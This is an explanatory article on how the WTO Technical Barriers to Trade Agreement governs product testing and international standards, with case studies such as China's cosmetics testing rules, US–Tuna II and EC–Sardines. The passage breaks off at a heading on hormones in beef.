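# World Trade Organization rules as a driver of international testing standards and recognition

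## Product testing as a trade barrier and the treaty that governs it

The *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (TBT Agreement) is a treaty of the World Trade Organization (WTO), through which governments negotiate trade rules and settle disputes about them. It has bound every WTO member since it took effect in 1995 or since the member joined. It covers government rules for products, such as safety limits and labels, and the tests, inspections and certificates used to check compliance. Most of these measures serve ordinary public purposes, but they can keep foreign goods out as effectively as a tariff, whether or not governments intend them to.

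Cosmetics exports to China are an example. Until 2021, a European company that wanted to sell an ordinary shampoo or mascara in Chinese shops had to have it tested on animals first, even if it was already sold in Europe based on other safety evidence. The tests checked for eye and skin irritation and took place in Chinese laboratories, according to the campaign group Humane Society International. Brands that refuse animal testing on principle could not comply. *Exporting Cosmetics to China* (Tilner and Petino, 2022), a guide for small European firms, reports that some sold limited quantities through cross-border online platforms, where the requirement did not apply, and that others did not export to China at all. Makers of ordinary cosmetics in mainland China, however, had been able to submit a safety assessment report instead of animal tests since June 2014.

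On 1 May 2021 China extended its exemption from animal testing to imported ordinary cosmetics. Among other conditions, the manufacturer must supply a safety assessment and a certificate of good manufacturing practice (GMP) from a government agency in its own country. Britain set up a scheme to issue these certificates, and the entry *Animal testing required on UK exported cosmetic products into China* in the UK government's public register of trade barriers lists the problem as resolved in December 2021. Canada has no comprehensive national system for issuing them, according to the Canadian Trade Commissioner Service's *Practical guide for Canadian cosmetic products to be registered or filed*. The US Food and Drug Administration does not issue them either. Some American states do, but China does not always accept their certificates.

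The Personal Care Products Council (2026), which lobbies for US manufacturers, told American trade officials in July 2026 that ending China's certificate requirement for all cosmetics would raise US cosmetics exports there by 25.9%. The figure comes from the industry's own modelling and deserves some doubt. Under the requirement, two identical creams from equally clean factories can be treated differently because one government issues a certificate and the other does not. The council also complains that a sunscreen maker with clinical studies of sun protection and water resistance that other markets accept may still have to supply further tests or documents for China alone.

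### Technical regulations, standards and conformity assessment procedures

Annex 1 of the TBT Agreement defines the measures that the treaty covers. A technical regulation is a document that "lays down product characteristics or their related processes and production methods", and compliance with it is mandatory. A rule about labels, symbols or packaging alone can also qualify. A standard has similar content, but a recognised body issues it "for common and repeated use" and compliance is voluntary. A conformity assessment procedure is any procedure "used, directly or indirectly, to determine that relevant requirements" in a technical regulation or standard are met. Examples in the annex include sampling, testing, inspection, registration and accreditation (a formal finding that a laboratory or certifier is competent to do specified work).

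A technical regulation, a standard and a conformity assessment procedure can all apply to one electric kettle. A national law that bars shops from selling kettles that do not switch themselves off when they boil dry would be a technical regulation. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes standards for electrical goods, publishes a safety standard for appliances that heat liquids, IEC 60335-2-15. Compliance is voluntary, so the document counts as a standard under the treaty. If a government makes it compulsory, its contents become part of a technical regulation. The conformity assessment procedure is whatever the government requires as proof that the kettle complies, such as a laboratory test in which it boils dry, a factory inspection, a certificate or an entry in a register.

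The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers product requirements and testing in different articles. A dispute over how hot a kettle's handle may get concerns the technical regulation and falls under Article 2. A dispute over whether every shipment needs a new test, or whether a laboratory in the exporting country may run it, concerns conformity assessment and falls under Articles 5 and 6. A safe kettle can meet the technical regulation and still be held at the border because of the testing requirements.

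Most litigation has concerned what counts as a "technical regulation". METI's *Standards and Conformity Assessment Systems*, a chapter in the Japanese trade ministry's survey of WTO law, draws three conditions from the rulings: the products must be identifiable, the document must lay down their characteristics, and compliance must be mandatory. In *EC – Asbestos*, a dispute over a French ban, a panel (the tribunal that first hears a case) thought the ban too general to meet the definition because it did not name particular products. The Appellate Body, which hears appeals from panels, disagreed because a rule that all products must be free of asbestos identifies the products and gives them a characteristic, although a negative one.

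*US – Tuna II* broadened the definition of a technical regulation. The United States let sellers label tuna dolphin-safe only if it was caught by certain methods. It argued that the scheme was voluntary because anyone could sell tuna without the label. The Appellate Body held that the scheme was mandatory because no one could use the label on other terms, though one panelist in the earlier round had agreed with the United States. A scheme that a government calls voluntary can therefore come under the stricter rules for technical regulations. The definition does have limits. *EU – Seal Products* concerned a ban on seal goods with exceptions that depended on who had hunted the animal and why. The Appellate Body held that the ban did not lay down product characteristics.

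### From the Standards Code to the WTO

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that preceded the WTO, already forbade governments to treat imports worse than domestic goods. But its negotiators concentrated on tariffs and other border measures, and left product rules largely to each country. METI explains that as tariffs fell, the effect of those rules on trade became easier to see. In 1979 the Tokyo Round of trade talks produced a separate agreement on product rules, usually called the Standards Code. It bound only the governments that signed it, and a limited number did.

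The 1979 code, formally the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, already contained much of the later law on testing. Article 5 required that tests on imports be "no more complex and no less expeditious" than tests on comparable domestic goods. It also asked governments to accept foreign test results "whenever possible", if they were satisfied with the methods.

The United States invoked these rules in a 1982 dispute with Japan over metal baseball bats. In Japan, a metal bat needed an "S" safety mark before the country's rubberized baseball league would approve it. Japanese manufacturers could register their factories, pass an inspection and from then on certify their own bats. According to the American complaint, GATT's *Request for Initiation of Dispute Settlement Procedures Under Article 14.4* (1982), the Japanese inspection institute refused in June 1982 to register a US factory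 and told the producer that inspectors would check each shipment on arrival. The complaint concerned access to the cheaper procedure, self-certification, rather than the quality of the bats. The two governments consulted in August, and the United States then asked the code's committee to investigate. The WTO's *Participation in GATT Disputes (1948-1995)* lists no panel or report for the case, though Coccodrilli (1983), in *Dispute Settlement Pursuant to the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, examined its effect on Japan's standards laws.

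The next round of talks, the Uruguay Round, created the WTO and replaced the code with the present treaty, the TBT Agreement. Countries could no longer choose whether to sign, because the agreement binds every WTO member. It also covers production methods as well as finished products. Article 5 of the code had compared tests on imports with tests on domestic goods, so a government that tested both with equal severity complied with it (a separate ban on unnecessary obstacles applied to certification systems). Since 1995, a test can breach the treaty even if domestic producers face it too.

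### The main duties

The treaty sets out its duties twice, once for product rules and once for testing. The wording is often close but rarely identical.

| Duty | Product rules | Testing and certification |
|---|---|---|
| No discrimination | Article 2.1 | Article 5.1.1 |
| No unnecessary obstacles to trade | Article 2.2 | Article 5.1.2 |
| Use of international standards or guides | Article 2.4 | Article 5.4 |
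| Recognition of other countries' rules or results | Article 2.7 | Article 6 |
| Advance notice and publication | Articles 2.9 to 2.12 | Articles 5.6 to 5.9 |

The ban on discrimination combines two older principles. National treatment means a government must treat imports no less favourably than comparable domestic goods. Most-favoured-nation treatment means it must treat imports from one member no less favourably than comparable goods from any other country. Both apply even to rules that look neutral. In *US – Clove Cigarettes*, the United States banned most flavoured cigarettes, including clove cigarettes exported by Indonesia, but allowed menthol cigarettes, which were largely American-made. The Appellate Body found a breach. It accepted, as METI recounts, that a rule may hurt imports more than domestic goods if the difference stems from a "legitimate regulatory distinction", which it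 judged by whether the rule was even-handed in its design and operation.

The Chinese cosmetics rule would raise both principles. National treatment is at issue because, between 2014 and 2021, domestic makers of ordinary cosmetics could use documents to get their products to market and importers could not. The certificate condition is harder to judge because it is the same for every exporting country but burdens firms whose governments issue no certificates. China could reply that its own manufacturers also need a GMP licence, and that a foreign regulator's certificate takes the place of its own supervision of factories abroad. A panel would have to decide whether the American and Canadian firms are "in a comparable situation" (Article 5.1.1) to firms whose regulators issue certificates.

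The ban on unnecessary obstacles to trade applies even to rules that do not discriminate. Under Article 2.2, a product rule must pursue a legitimate objective and restrict trade no more than that objective requires. The article names national security, the prevention of deceptive practices, health and safety, and the environment, but governments may pursue other legitimate aims. Under Article 5.1.2, testing procedures must be no stricter than the importing country needs for "adequate confidence" that products conform.

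Members must also base their rules and procedures on relevant international standards or guides, subject to exceptions. A government need only give "positive consideration" to accepting another country's product rule as equivalent to its own. It has a firmer duty to accept foreign test results, but only where it is satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance. A government must notify other members of a draft rule or procedure, while it can still make changes, if the draft may significantly affect trade and either departs from international standards or has no relevant standard to follow.

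### How a WTO dispute runs

Only governments can be parties to a WTO dispute, so a company that objects to a foreign test has to persuade its own government to bring a case. American firms can formally petition theirs under section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. Tuthill, Guth and colleagues (1985), in *Review of the Effectiveness of Trade Dispute Settlement Under the GATT*, a study for the US Senate, counted 11 American complaints that had begun with such petitions. A private laboratory or standards association cannot be a respondent, but Article 14.4 of the TBT Agreement lets a member complain against the government of the country where the body operates if that government has not achieved satisfactory results and the complainant's trade suffers significantly.

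A case starts with consultations, and many are settled at that stage. METI's *Dispute Settlement Procedures under WTO* notes that governments also settled many disputes this way under GATT. If consultations fail to settle the dispute within 60 days, the complainant can request a panel. The panel, normally three people, hears both governments and writes a report on the facts and the law. In a TBT case, it may appoint a group of technical experts. Either side could then appeal to the Appellate Body on points of law, until that body lost its members.

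After the WTO's members, sitting as the Dispute Settlement Body, adopt a report against a government, that government gets a reasonable period to bring its measure into line with WTO rules. The ruling does not strike down the domestic law, and the exporter receives no damages. If the government does nothing, the complainant can seek compensation, usually in the form of lower tariffs on other goods, or ask permission to retaliate. Retaliation typically means higher tariffs on imports from the losing country, up to the value of the trade harm. Those tariffs can fall on firms with no connection to the dispute.

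The older GATT system was much easier to obstruct. As Tuthill and colleagues describe, setting up a panel and adopting its report each required a consensus that included the disputing parties. The accused government could therefore block either step. Under the 1995 rules, a panel goes ahead and its report takes effect unless every member agrees otherwise, including the one that stands to gain. In the International Trade Administration's *WTO Statement of Administrative Action (Dispute Settlement Understanding)*, the US government presented the change as an answer to its own long-standing complaints. Governments used the new procedure readily. The United States was a party to 46 of the disputes in the Senate study from 1948 to 1985, while GAO (2000), the audit office of the US Congress, counted 42 completed American cases in roughly the WTO's first five years. The two counts define a case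 differently, but the pace clearly rose.

### Why food and plant health have a separate treaty

Article 1.5 of the TBT Agreement excludes measures covered by the Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement), the WTO treaty on food safety and animal and plant health. The purpose of a measure determines which treaty applies. A limit on pesticide residue in apples or an inspection for fruit pests is an SPS measure. A rule on grading apples by size falls under the TBT Agreement, as do rules on kettles and cosmetics.

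The split largely results from how the talks were organised. The 1979 code covered agricultural products and had no such exclusion. In the Uruguay Round, METI reports, governments negotiated the health rules as part of the agricultural talks. Farm exporters worried that countries would give up tariffs and quotas on food but use health inspections to restore the same protection. The talks produced a separate agreement that, unlike the TBT Agreement, requires SPS measures to be based on scientific evidence and a risk assessment. Under the TBT Agreement, science is one of several considerations, and governments may regulate for reasons that laboratory tests cannot settle, such as preventing deception.

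Otherwise the two treaties share much of their structure, including duties on international standards, equivalence and notification. They are most alike on testing. Annex C of the SPS Agreement, which covers control, inspection and approval procedures, repeats much of Article 5.2 of the TBT Agreement on processing times, information demands, fees and samples, in places almost word for word. Governments have litigated these provisions more often over food than over manufactured goods, so a good part of the guidance on how a country may test manufactured goods comes from disputes about meat, fruit and genetically modified crops.

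## What counts as an international standard

Under Article 2.5 of the TBT Agreement, a panel must presume that a technical regulation creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade if it accords with a relevant international standard and serves an aim that the treaty lists. The complainant can still try to prove otherwise. A government that departs from a relevant international standard or testing guide needs a reason that Article 2.4 or 5.4 accepts. The outcome of a trade dispute can therefore depend on whether a voluntary document qualifies as international.

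The SPS Agreement names three bodies whose standards count as international: the Codex Alimentarius Commission (a United Nations body) for food, the World Organisation for Animal Health for animals, and the International Plant Protection Convention for plants. The TBT Agreement names no bodies and does not define an "international standard", but it does define an "international body or system" as one "whose membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all Members".

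In practice, governments cite a wide range of bodies. *International Standards and the WTO TBT Agreement* (Wijkström and McDaniels, 2013) reviews the trade concerns (complaints short of a legal dispute) that governments had raised in the TBT Committee up to November 2012. International standards came up in 129 of the 364 concerns, and delegates mentioned more than forty bodies. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, appeared in 30% of the 129, Codex in 19% and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) in 12%. When one government accused another of ignoring a standard, the second usually gave no clear reason. Some rejected the standard outright, often because of who had written it or how.

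### The Six Principles

In November 2000 the TBT Committee, on which every WTO member sits, agreed on six principles for bodies that write international standards, guides and recommendations. *How Does the Regular Work of WTO Influence Regional Trade Agreements?* (McDaniels, Molina and Wijkström, 2018) describes this decision as arguably the committee's most important in over twenty years. A WTO compilation (2017) includes its full text.

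**Transparency.** A body should announce early that it plans a new standard and, while changes are still possible, tell its members what the standard will cover and why. It should supply the draft on request, allow enough time for written comments, take those comments into account and publish the final text promptly. It should also publish its work programme periodically. For example, if a committee planned new limits on the temperature of kettle handles, a manufacturer in any WTO member should be able to find out before the limits were final.

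Under the principle of **openness**, the relevant bodies of all WTO members should be able to join an international standards body without discrimination and take part at every stage, from proposing new work to voting on the result. A standards body that admitted every country but let only its founders write the drafts would not comply.

**Impartiality and consensus.** The process should not favour a particular supplier, country or region, including in the price of documents and the right to turn the standard into a national one. Bodies should also have procedures for reaching consensus, in which they hear every side and try to settle disagreements. This does not rule out voting, which the openness principle lists among the stages in which members should be able to take part.

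The principle of **effectiveness and relevance** concerns the content of standards as well as procedure. Standards should respond to regulatory and market needs and to scientific developments, without distorting competition or stifling innovation. They should not favour the characteristics of one region when other regions have different needs. Where possible, they should specify performance instead of design. For example, a kettle standard should limit the handle's temperature and let the manufacturer choose the plastic. Standards bodies also need a way to find and review standards that have become obsolete.

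**Coherence.** International bodies should avoid duplicating each other's work or issuing conflicting standards, and should cooperate to prevent it.

**Development dimension.** Bodies should look for tangible ways to help developing countries take part, because a country with the right to attend may still be unable to send anyone. The decision suggests technical assistance and training.

The six principles set out what standards bodies "should" do, but the decision creates no procedure for checking compliance. Bodies can therefore assess themselves, as the American safety-standards organisation UL Standards & Engagement did in *UL Standards and Engagement's Adherence to the WTO Principles* (2024). Such a document is weak evidence of compliance, but it suggests that a standards body sees some advantage in claiming to comply.

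The decision's legal status was also doubtful at first. The panel in *EC – Sardines*, a dispute over fish labels, called the decision a "policy statement of preference" that did not control the treaty's meaning. The Appellate Body took a different view in 2012.

### The dolphin-safe label

In *US – Tuna II*, the Appellate Body decided that the American conditions for a dolphin-safe label were a technical regulation. Mexico also argued that the United States should have based these conditions on an existing international standard, and pointed to the definition of "dolphin-safe" under the Agreement on the International Dolphin Conservation Program (AIDCP), a treaty on tuna fishing in the eastern Pacific.

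The AIDCP took effect in 1999 among thirteen states, including the United States, and its members created a dolphin-safe label in 2001. Weiler, Arato and colleagues (2025) recount in the casebook *International Trade Law Through the Cases* that the American delegation supported the label, but critics said it allowed more dolphin deaths than the existing American scheme. Environmental groups sued and blocked its adoption in the United States.

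The panel agreed with Mexico that the AIDCP definition was a relevant international standard, but rejected the claim because Mexico had not shown that the standard would achieve the American objectives at the level of protection the United States had chosen. The United States won on this point but appealed the reasoning.

The Appellate Body based its definition of an international standard partly on the treaty and partly on a 1991 ISO/IEC guide to terminology. The standard must come from an international standardizing body. That body must have "recognized activities in standardization" and be open to the relevant bodies of all WTO members, but it need not be a formal organisation with its own constitution and administration.

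The AIDCP did not meet the membership requirement because a new country could join only if the existing parties invited it. Mexico called the invitation a formality and said that no other country had expressed interest in joining. The Appellate Body said an invitation would be a formality only if it followed automatically once a country expressed interest, which Mexico had not shown. Nobody disputed that the parties decided on invitations by consensus, so each had a veto.

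A body must also be open throughout the development of a standard. This weakened Mexico's further argument that the AIDCP had been open when its members wrote the definition. Accession rules that disadvantage some WTO members, in law or in practice, also count against a body.

The Appellate Body decided the case on membership, so it did not rule on whether the AIDCP's standardizing activities were recognised, but it did explain what recognition involves. WTO members must at least have reason to expect that the body is working on standards. Participation by more countries strengthens the case for recognition, although it may not be enough on its own. Standardization need not be the body's main function, and a single standard can suffice, which leaves room for new bodies. The Appellate Body took the lack of a list of bodies in the treaty as a sign that the treaty was also meant to encourage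 standards from bodies that were not yet active when it was made.

The ruling also raised the status of the Six Principles. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters must take account of a later agreement between the parties about what their treaty means. The Appellate Body held that the committee's decision could count as such an agreement, since all WTO members had adopted it by consensus to clarify the concept of an international standard. The decision's weight in a given case depends on how specifically it bears on the term in dispute, and here it bore directly on "open" and "recognized activities".

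Japan argued that no standard should qualify if the body that developed it had disregarded the six principles. The Appellate Body instead treated compliance with them as evidence that makes recognition easier to establish. On that reasoning, a body that did little for developing countries would have a weaker claim to recognition but would not automatically fail. Openness, however, is mandatory because the treaty's definition of an international body requires it.

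### The tobacco guidelines

A text can have wide support and come from a body with open membership without being an international standard, as Australia found when it defended its plain packaging law. The law bans logos, brand colours and promotional text from cigarette packs, and Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Honduras and Indonesia challenged it. Australia argued, as part of its defence, that two sets of guidelines under the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a treaty with about 180 parties, were an international standard. Both recommend plain packaging, so that status would have given Australia's law the presumption in Article 2.5. According to *Lessons from the WTO Plain Packaging reports* on EJIL: Talk!, no panel had previously had to decide whether a standard existed for the purposes of that article.

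The panel ruled against Australia on this argument in June 2018. A standard must provide rules, guidelines or characteristics "for common and repeated use", and in the panel's view the recommendations on plain packaging did not. The McCabe Centre for Law and Cancer's *The WTO Panel Report in Australia* (2018) explains that the guidelines describe ways for governments to carry out a binding obligation and leave them some freedom to suit national conditions, so two countries could both follow them and still require different packs. The panel also had trouble identifying which passages together formed the "document" that the definition requires.

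The panel's reasoning is open to question because the treaty's definition expressly includes "guidelines", which usually leave some choice. The panel limited its finding to plain packaging, so other parts of the tobacco guidelines could still qualify as international standards. The finding's effect on testing is uncertain because Article 5.4 refers to "guides or recommendations issued by international standardizing bodies", and a panel might read those words more broadly than "standards".

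Australia won the case anyway, because the complainants still had to prove that the law restricted trade more than necessary, and they failed. According to *The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in the WTO Panel's decision* (Zhou, 2019), the panel also used the convention and its guidelines as evidence in Australia's favour, for instance to support findings that packaging promotes tobacco and that higher taxes would complement plain packaging instead of replacing it. Only two of the five disputing countries, Australia and Honduras, were parties to the convention. The Appellate Body upheld the main findings in June 2020, and the WTO's one-page summary of the dispute, *Australia*, mentions no ruling on Article 2.5.

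### Split votes, consortia and clubs

In July 1995 the Codex commission voted by secret ballot on residue limits for growth-promoting hormones in meat. The limits passed by 33 votes to 29, as Bevilaqua reports in *The Codex Alimentarius Commission and its Influence*. The European Community had banned these hormones since 1988. A British minister told Parliament that October that such limits do not bind Codex members (Hansard, 1995). This was true under Codex's own rules, but the SPS Agreement, in effect since January, gave Codex standards legal weight in trade disputes. The United States soon relied on the limits in *EC – Hormones*, its challenge to the European ban.

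Codex had an even closer vote in 2012, on limits for ractopamine, a drug that keeps pigs lean. USDA (2012), the US agriculture department, reports that delegates voted 92 to 41 for a secret ballot, then 68 to 64 to go ahead with a vote on adoption, and 69 to 67 to adopt the limits. The United States welcomed the result but said that voting should be a rare exception to consensus. Burkard (2017), in *The Ractopamine Dispute in the Codex Alimentarius Commission*, traces the increase in majority voting to the link with the WTO, which meant that officials who had once set food standards by consensus now had to consider possible trade disputes.

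Because the SPS Agreement names Codex, these limits count as international standards for food safety despite the divided vote. It is less clear whether a standard adopted without consensus counts as international under the TBT Agreement. A note to that agreement's definition of a standard says that the international standardization community works by consensus, but that the agreement also covers documents "that are not based on consensus". In *EC – Sardines* the Appellate Body relied on this note to hold that a standard can qualify without consensus. In *US – Tuna II*, however, it said that it did not need to decide whether an *international* standard must rest on consensus. A government could therefore still argue that a standard adopted by a narrow majority is not an international standard, though the ruling in *EC – Sardines* is against it.

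China, Japan, South Korea and the European Union complained that US packaging rules for lithium batteries on aircraft were stricter than the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. According to Wijkström and McDaniels, the United States replied that ICAO had not considered all the relevant science. The discussion also covered ICAO's practice of deciding by vote, which does not follow the Six Principles on consensus.

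Companies often form consortia to write technical specifications together because they need compatible products quickly. The Appellate Body's definition does not exclude private bodies, but the relevant bodies of all WTO members must be able to join. A consortium that admits only selected firms would not qualify. If any company in the world can join for a fee, it is unclear whether the consortium qualifies, because individual companies may not be "relevant bodies" of their countries. A specification that favours one supplier's technology would also conflict with the principle of impartiality.

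In *US – Clove Cigarettes*, Indonesia appeared to suggest that the United States should have used a method from ASTM, an American standards organisation, for measuring smell and taste thresholds. But Indonesia made no claim under Article 2.4, so the panel did not have to decide whether the method was an international standard.

A consortium can avoid the uncertainty by taking its specification to an established international body. Adobe's Portable Document Format (PDF) was already a commercial success when, in 2005, ISO incorporated it into a standard for long-term document storage. A government can defend citing the ISO standard much more easily than citing Adobe's specification.

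*US – Tuna II* makes it fairly clear that a club of governments is not an international body if its existing members can keep other countries out. Opening membership after the text is finished would probably be too late, since all WTO members must be able to take part at every stage. The club could change its rules and develop the standard again, or submit the text to a body with open membership. Until then, the standard may still be useful as evidence, as the tobacco guidelines were, but other WTO members have no duty under Article 2.4 to use it.

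### Whose standards they are

In the Doha Round, the trade talks that began in 2001, WTO members also argued over whether to end the uncertainty by naming the approved bodies in the rules. Supporters argued that competing standards split markets, raise costs and make it easier for protectionist interests to capture regulators. If regulators relied on a few international bodies, companies and governments everywhere would have a reason to take part in them.

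Other members replied that a list would endorse all of those bodies' standards before anyone had examined them, even standards that mainly reflected the interests of a few countries. They also doubted that a few bodies could cover every product. Their position is close to the usual American view. Weiss (2016), writing in ASTM's magazine, argued that a standard is international because of how it is developed, not which body issues it. ASTM and other American organisations also have a commercial interest in this argument, since they sell standards internationally and would lose most from a list limited to ISO, the IEC and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications.

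The American position partly reflects a complaint about European influence. ISO and the IEC give each participating country one vote on a draft standard, so the European Union's 27 members can cast up to 27 votes and the United States one. But each of the 27 is a separate WTO member, and giving each country one vote is hard to call discrimination. The complaint is stronger if European bodies agree on a position beforehand and vote together, because the principle of impartiality also forbids favouring a region.

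Countries also send different kinds of organisations to represent them. The American National Standards Institute, a private organisation, represents the United States in ISO and the IEC, while many European countries send quasi-governmental bodies. The ITU's members are governments, although companies can take part in its technical work.

In a dispute over olive oil, the United States and the European Union both accepted the general idea of following international standards, but each picked the body that suited it. The United States complained that European rules followed the grading standards of the International Olive Council. It did not accept the Council as an international body because only European and Mediterranean members had contributed to those standards. The European Union complained in turn that American rules departed from Codex standards.

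China has taken a larger role in these bodies. In one trade concern described by Wijkström and McDaniels, the United States and the European Union objected to a Chinese requirement that mobile phones with internet access support China's own wireless standard, WAPI, as well as the international Wi-Fi standard. China answered that the international standard alone was not secure enough. Chinese officials and executives have since led all three main organisations: Zhao Houlin headed the ITU from 2015 to 2022, Zhang Xiaogang was president of ISO from 2015 to 2017, and Shu Yinbiao was president of the IEC from 2020 to 2022. Some American and European commentators see a bid to write Chinese technology into global rules. However, standards are written by technical committees, where a Chinese proposal needs support from other countries. American and European companies have also sent experts and drafted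 proposals for decades, and the treaty calls for every member to do the same.

Poorer countries have the strongest grounds for complaint. A small country may have few technical experts and few companies interested in sending them to meetings abroad, so its needs can be overlooked even in a body it is free to join. Article 12.5 of the treaty requires members to take reasonable measures to ensure that international bodies make representative participation easier, and Article 12.4 exempts developing countries from using standards that do not suit their development, financial and trade needs. But that exemption applies to their own rules, so it does little for an exporter who has to meet a richer country's rule based on a standard that the exporter's government had no part in writing.

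A body probably still counts as international in law even if developing countries participate little in its work. The Appellate Body warned about rules for joining that disadvantage some countries in practice, and ISO does not bar countries for being poor. The Six Principles go further and state that bodies should not exclude developing countries in practice, but no ruling has addressed how much help that requires.

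Wijkström and McDaniels doubt that any body can be fully open, work by consensus and still produce the best technical content. Slow negotiations may drive work into private or regional groups, which would defeat the purpose of having international standards. They propose concentrating on good procedures and sound science, so that governments find a standard harder to dismiss. This might have helped with lithium batteries, where the United States said that relevant evidence was missing. The ractopamine vote suggests that this approach has limits. WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* reports that an independent expert committee had found that the proposed residue levels would not affect human health, but 67 delegations still voted against them.

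## What it means to base a national rule on an international standard

Once a document counts as an international standard, governments that regulate the same subject must use it "as a basis for" their own rules. They need not copy it, and they may set it aside if it would not achieve their aim. Two disputes, one over tinned fish and one over beef, show how much freedom this leaves them.

### The wording of Articles 2.4 and 5.4

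Article 2.4 of the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* requires a government regulating a product to use the relevant international standard, or the relevant parts of it, as a basis for its technical regulation if that standard exists or is close to completion. The government is exempt if the standard would be "an ineffective or inappropriate means" of achieving a legitimate objective, for example because of climate, geography or fundamental technological problems. In La Paz, water boils at about 88°C, so Bolivia might argue that a kettle standard whose safety cut-off assumes boiling at 100°C would not protect its people.

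Article 5.4 sets a similar duty for testing and certification, with different exceptions.

| | Product rules (Article 2.4) | Testing and certification (Article 5.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents to use | International standards | Guides or recommendations of international standardizing bodies |
| Ground for departure | Ineffective or inappropriate for the legitimate objective | Inappropriate for the member concerned |
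| Examples in the text | Climate, geography, technology | National security, deceptive practices, health and safety, the environment, climate, geography, technology, infrastructure |
| Duty to explain | On request, under Article 2.5 | On request, under Article 5.4 itself |

Health and national security are among the examples in Article 5.4 but not in Article 2.4. Both are still legitimate objectives under Article 2.2, so a government that regulates for security can depart from a product standard that would not deliver the security it wants. Under Article 5.4, the security concern can itself make a testing guide inappropriate, even if tests under the guide would be accurate. For example, a government might not want foreign laboratories to learn the weaknesses of equipment its power companies use.

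Only Article 5.4 mentions infrastructure, and this helps a country that lacks the laboratories a guide calls for. But a government that departs from a testing guide must "duly" explain why to any member that asks, so citing national security alone would probably not be enough under this article. The treaty's general security exception might still apply.

### The sardines dispute

A 1989 European regulation allowed only *Sardina pilchardus*, a fish that lives mainly off the coasts of Europe and North Africa, to carry the name "sardines" on a tin. This excluded *Sardinops sagax*, a related fish from a different genus that lives mainly in the eastern Pacific, off Peru and Chile. According to BakeryandSnacks' *Peru gains victory over EU sardine labelling* (2002), the European Union (EU) wanted Peruvian exporters to call their fish "pilchards" or "sprats", and Peru saw this as protection for Europe's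 fishing industry.

Codex, the UN food standards body, adopted a standard for tinned sardines in 1978. It covers 21 species and reserves the plain name "sardines" for *Sardina pilchardus*. The other 20 may be sold as "X sardines", where X is a country, a geographic area, the species or its common name. Peru's exporters could therefore have sold "Peruvian sardines" under the Codex standard but not under the European regulation. Peru began a WTO case, *EC – Sardines*, in March 2001.

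The EU first argued that Article 2.4 governs only the drafting and adoption of rules, and it had adopted its own rule before the treaty took effect in 1995. The WTO's Appellate Body rejected this argument in *European Communities* (2002). Article 2.4 uses the present tense, and under Article 2.6, governments that already have a rule are expected to help write the international standard, which would make little sense if they could then ignore it. The panel had also reasoned that governments could otherwise avoid future standards by legislating first. The duty therefore continues after a rule is in place, and a regulation that complies today may need to change when an international body adopts a new standard.

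The EU also argued that the Codex standard was largely irrelevant because the European regulation dealt only with *Sardina pilchardus*. The Appellate Body compared this to claiming that a minimum driving age of 16 does not concern people under 16. The regulation also affected other fish, because they could not be sold under the name it reserved for *Sardina pilchardus*.

The main legal question was what "as a basis for" means. The EU argued that a "rational relationship" between the standard and the regulation was enough, and that its regulation met this test because it contained the Codex rule on the plain name. The Appellate Body found no support for this test in Article 2.4. It consulted dictionary definitions such as "main constituent" and "determining principle", and concluded that one thing is the basis for another only if they have a "very strong and very close relationship". It declined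 to define that relationship in general, but held that, at a minimum, a regulation that contradicts a standard does not use it as a basis.

The comparison must also cover every part of the standard that bears on the disputed requirement. The EU had adopted the Codex rule that favoured European fish but prohibited what the next Codex rule allowed. Because its regulation contradicted the standard, it could be upheld only if the standard was ineffective or inappropriate for the EU's objectives.

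### Who has to prove that the standard would work

The panel had required the EU to prove that the Codex standard was ineffective or inappropriate, reasoning that the government that wrote a regulation knows its aims best. The Appellate Body reversed this and put the burden on Peru, the complainant. A complainant must show both that the regulation does not use the standard as a basis and that the standard would be effective and appropriate. A standard is effective if it can achieve the regulation's objective, and appropriate if it is a suitable way to do so.

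Peru objected that a complainant may struggle to learn what a foreign regulation is for. The Appellate Body replied that Article 2.5 obliges governments to explain their regulations on request, that each member must run an enquiry point for such questions, and that more information emerges during the dispute. Peru doubted that governments would always answer fully. The Appellate Body said it had to assume that they would act in good faith, though this may not help a small country that receives an evasive reply.

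Peru accepted the EU's three objectives of market transparency, consumer protection and fair competition, but disputed the factual claim behind them, that European shoppers understood "sardines" to mean only *Sardina pilchardus*. If this was true, even the label "Peruvian sardines" would mislead them. The panel looked at dictionaries, including one published in cooperation with the European Commission. It also considered national regulations, a letter from Britain's Consumers' Association, and the names that Canadian exporters used for herring sold in Britain and the Netherlands. The EU submitted tins, labels and supermarket receipts to show that shoppers expected each fish to have its own name. The panel was not persuaded, and it refused to consider letters from other European consumer groups because they arrived too late.

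The panel concluded that "it has not been established" that consumers in most EU countries had always linked the name only to the European fish. This finding is hard to reconcile with the Appellate Body's ruling that Peru bore the burden of proof, because a lack of evidence about consumers should then have counted against Peru. The Appellate Body nevertheless upheld the result because the panel had also found Peru's evidence sufficient.

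### What Europe changed

The WTO's members adopted the ruling in October 2002, and the two sides eventually agreed on a deadline of 1 July 2003, according to *Trade Description of Sardines*, a case summary from the US trade representative's office. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1181/2003* (2003) then allowed the other Codex species to carry the word "sardines" if their full scientific name followed it. Peruvian exporters could write "sardines *Sardinops sagax*" but still not "Peruvian sardines". The Commission thought that geographic names alone were not distinctive enough and that combining "sardines" with a fish's common name would cause confusion.

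The Appellate Body had read the Codex standard as offering four ways to qualify the name, and the EU's new regulation accepted only one. It is uncertain whether that would have satisfied Article 2.4. The standard refers to the law and custom of the country of sale, which might support the EU's choice, but the EU excluded names that the standard permits. Peru and the EU told the WTO on 25 July 2003 that they had agreed on a solution, so no panel ruled on the new regulation.

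Five years later, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1345/2008* (2008) also required the label to give the catch area from a fixed list. For fish caught off Peru, that area is "Pacific Ocean". Peru had won the use of the word "sardines", but the EU still decided what else the label had to include.

### Hormones in beef

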